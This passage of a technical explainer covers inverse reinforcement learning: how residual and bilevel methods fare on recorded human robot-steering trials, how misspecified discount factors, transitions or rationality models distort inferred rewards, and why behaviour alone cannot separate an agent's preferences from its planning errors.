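Four pairs of people then steered simulated robots past each other, which gave 26 valid trials. In 19 of these, no equilibrium could be computed with the weights from the residual method. In the trial that the game model fitted best, the trajectory error was 353 for the residual method and 250 for a bilevel method. The bilevel method took 74 minutes per trial on average, compared with 0.55 seconds for the residual method.

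Karg and colleagues rejected the game model because even the bilevel errors were too large. The recorded speeds had several peaks, which suggests that people steered towards a series of intermediate points, while the model assumed a single target. But the researchers chose the rejection threshold by looking at plots, and the predicted positions were close to the recorded ones in most trials, so the model might still be good enough to keep a robot out of people's way.

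They conclude that an analyst can't use the residual to validate a model. They suggest using a slow bilevel method to establish which features work, then the residual method for fast estimates. They suspect that the same limits apply to residuals from other optimality conditions but have not proved it. The Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman bound of Pauwels and colleagues does guarantee a limit on the demonstration's extra cost, but trajectories with similar costs can be far apart.

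### Which wrong models an inference tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study which wrong assumptions about the agent still lead to a good enough inferred reward. A behavioural model is a rule that turns a reward into a policy. Suppose the analyst assumes the rule f, but the agent follows the rule g and has the reward R. The analyst sees the policy g(R) and infers a reward R′ for which f(R′) = g(R). The model f is robust to this mistake if R′ is equivalent to R for every R. The definition also requires that f can produce every policy g produces, and that R′ is equivalent to R when the agent does follow f.

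Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence for rewards R and R′. The weaker standard requires R and R′ to have the same optimal policies, and the stronger requires them to rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate apply both standards to three models of the demonstrator, which are the optimal agent, the Boltzmann-rational agent and the soft-optimal agent. The Boltzmann-rational agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s,a)), where Q assumes that all later actions will be optimal. The soft-optimal agent instead allows for its own later randomness, so it may prefer a slow direct train to a faster route on which it could miss a connection.

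| Model the analyst assumes | Agents for which it finds the right optimal policies | Agents for which it finds the right ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Only optimal agents that use every optimal action | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any agent that sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | Boltzmann-rational agents with any β |
| Soft-optimal | No simple description | Soft-optimal agents with any weight on entropy |

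The Boltzmann-rational model is therefore the most robust to misspecification. An analyst who uses it can be wrong about how often the agent makes mistakes, and even about which mistakes are common, as long as the agent takes the best actions most often in every state.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure how bad the errors can be. To compute the distance between two rewards, they remove differences that do not affect the ranking of policies, scale both rewards to the same length and compare the results. The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in the opposite order. For most pairs of rewards it is near 0.5, which means the two are almost unrelated.

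They prove that any error in the discount factor, however small, can lead to a distance of about 0.5 or more in any environment where actions matter. The reason is that the data cannot rule out large shaping terms. If the analyst assumes γ = 0.89 and the truth is 0.9, a shaping term under the wrong factor can be rewritten as

Φ(s) − 0.89Φ(s′) = [Φ(s) − 0.9Φ(s′)] + 0.01Φ(s′).

The part in brackets is harmless, but the last part is a real reward for reaching s′. With Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = −1,000, it is a penalty of 10 for each arrival at B. Under the assumed discount factor of 0.89, a reward with this term fits the agent that favours B as well as any other reward does. But an agent that optimises it with a factor of 0.9 avoids B.

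Errors in transition probabilities have a similar effect. Suppose the analyst believes that an action has two equally likely outcomes, while the true probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49. Adding 1,000 to the reward for the first outcome and subtracting 1,000 from the reward for the second leaves the action's expected reward unchanged in the analyst's model, but raises its true expected reward by 20.

Small errors in the observed policy can be even worse. Skalse and Abate prove that, for any model in which the policy changes continuously with the reward, arbitrarily small errors can lead to a distance close to 1. In the two-state world, an agent that heads for B 50.1 per cent of the time prefers B, and one that does so 49.9 per cent of the time prefers A, so confusing the two reverses the whole ranking.

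These are worst-case results, so they rule out guarantees but don't show that typical errors are large. If an analyst records 79 per cent instead of 80 for the agent that clearly prefers B, the inferred gap is 1.47 instead of 1.54, and the ranking is unchanged. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites experiments by Chan and others (2021) in which wrong models of human biases caused large errors in the inferred reward, but more accurate models reduced these errors.

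Restricting the possible rewards can also help. If the reward in the two-state world depends only on the state, the large shaping terms are impossible, and a wrong discount factor changes the size of the gap but not the ranking. However, the agent's actual reward has to satisfy the restriction.

### Why behaviour cannot separate wants from mistakes

An analyst might hope to avoid all these errors by learning how the agent plans from the same data as its reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this is impossible without further assumptions. Their argument has five premises:

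1. Behaviour results from a reward and a planner, which is whatever turns rewards into behaviour, including all the agent's biases. Even perfect data show only the behaviour.
2. Every reward is compatible with the data, because some planner ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour.
3. The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can generate. A program that generates a planner and a reward needs only a little extra code to generate the behaviour, so no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
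4. Some useless explanations are almost as simple as the behaviour. One combines a reward of zero with a planner that ignores rewards. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and assumes that the agent maximises its immediate reward.
5. An explanation that people would find reasonable is more complex, because it has to specify the person's biases in detail.

A preference for simplicity therefore favours the useless explanations. It also doesn't distinguish a reward from its opposite. An agent that heads for B may want to be at B and plan well, or want to be at A and always choose the worst plan. Reversing both the reward and the planner takes little extra code, so the two explanations are about equally simple.

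This ambiguity is worse than potential shaping because observing the agent in more environments may not remove it. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about the argument, points out that data never change the relative probability of two theories that make identical predictions. This doesn't matter if the aim is only to predict the agent's behavior, but a robot meant to help the agent should open the door to B under one explanation and lock it under the other.

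The fifth premise is the least secure, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. They support it with examples such as anchoring, in which irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay. A full explanation would have to include why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and sometimes change their minds in response to arguments. The third and fourth premises depend on the programming language, since an artificial language could give the reasonable explanation a very short code. The problem of opposite rewards does not depend on the fifth premise, and counting a program's running time as well as its length does not solve it.

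### Replies to the argument

Armstrong and Mindermann's own reply is to add normative assumptions about what counts as rational or as a plausible preference. People must already share some of these, because they often agree about what others want and when others are making mistakes. Residual methods make a very strong assumption of this kind by fixing the planner in advance. A weaker assumption is that the planner is close to noisily optimal, with the details learned from data. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Shah and others (2019) found significant practical difficulties in learning the planner and the reward in separate steps.

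Evidence about how the agent reaches its decisions can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, but Bob is playing very confidently, and she calls instead of folding. She may want to win money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. Both explanations fit her call, but the steps of her reasoning would show which is right. Identifying those steps in a human brain requires knowing what its internal signals mean, which is itself a difficult problem.

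The analyst can also settle for partial recovery. The result for Boltzmann-rational agents shows that the analyst can find the optimal policies without a full account of the person's biases, if the person chooses the best actions most often. This condition is still a normative assumption. It fails for someone who usually gives in to a temptation they would prefer to resist, and the analyst cannot detect that failure from the data alone.

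### Checking a recovered reward

The easiest check is the size of the smallest residual. A large value shows that the data and the model don't match, but noise or an unknown constraint could be the reason. The value also depends on units. The sum for the two-step plan is 0.08 when the plan is in metres and 800 when it is in centimetres. Dividing the sum by its value at w = 0, which is 0.4 for the plan in metres, gives 20 per cent in any units, but there is no general rule for how small this ratio should be. A small residual can be misleading too. The wrong discount factor leaves no residual, and adding features or multipliers can reduce the residual without making the model more accurate.

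A stronger check is to solve the forward problem once with the recovered weights and compare the result with the recording. For the two-step plan without x₁, the predicted controls are both −0.4, while the recorded ones were −0.6 and −0.2. The predicted final state is correct, but the timing is wrong. This check would also have exposed the failures in the robot games. The check can raise a false alarm if the solver stops at a poor local optimum or finds a different equilibrium from the one the agents reached. It also misses errors that cancel when the analyst uses the same wrong model to infer the reward and to solve the forward problem. For example, an analyst who assumes a discount factor of 0.5 both times gets the recorded 80 per cent back.

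Predicting behaviour in new situations can reveal such errors, but only if the competing explanations predict different behaviour there. More recordings of the original two-state world would not show that the discount factor is wrong, but a single final choice between the rooms would provide some evidence, and many such choices would be conclusive. The 40-metre drive distinguishes a driver who minds acceleration from one who minds jerk. No new situation can distinguish an agent that wants B and plans well from one that wants A and always plans badly, because both explanations predict the same behaviour everywhere.
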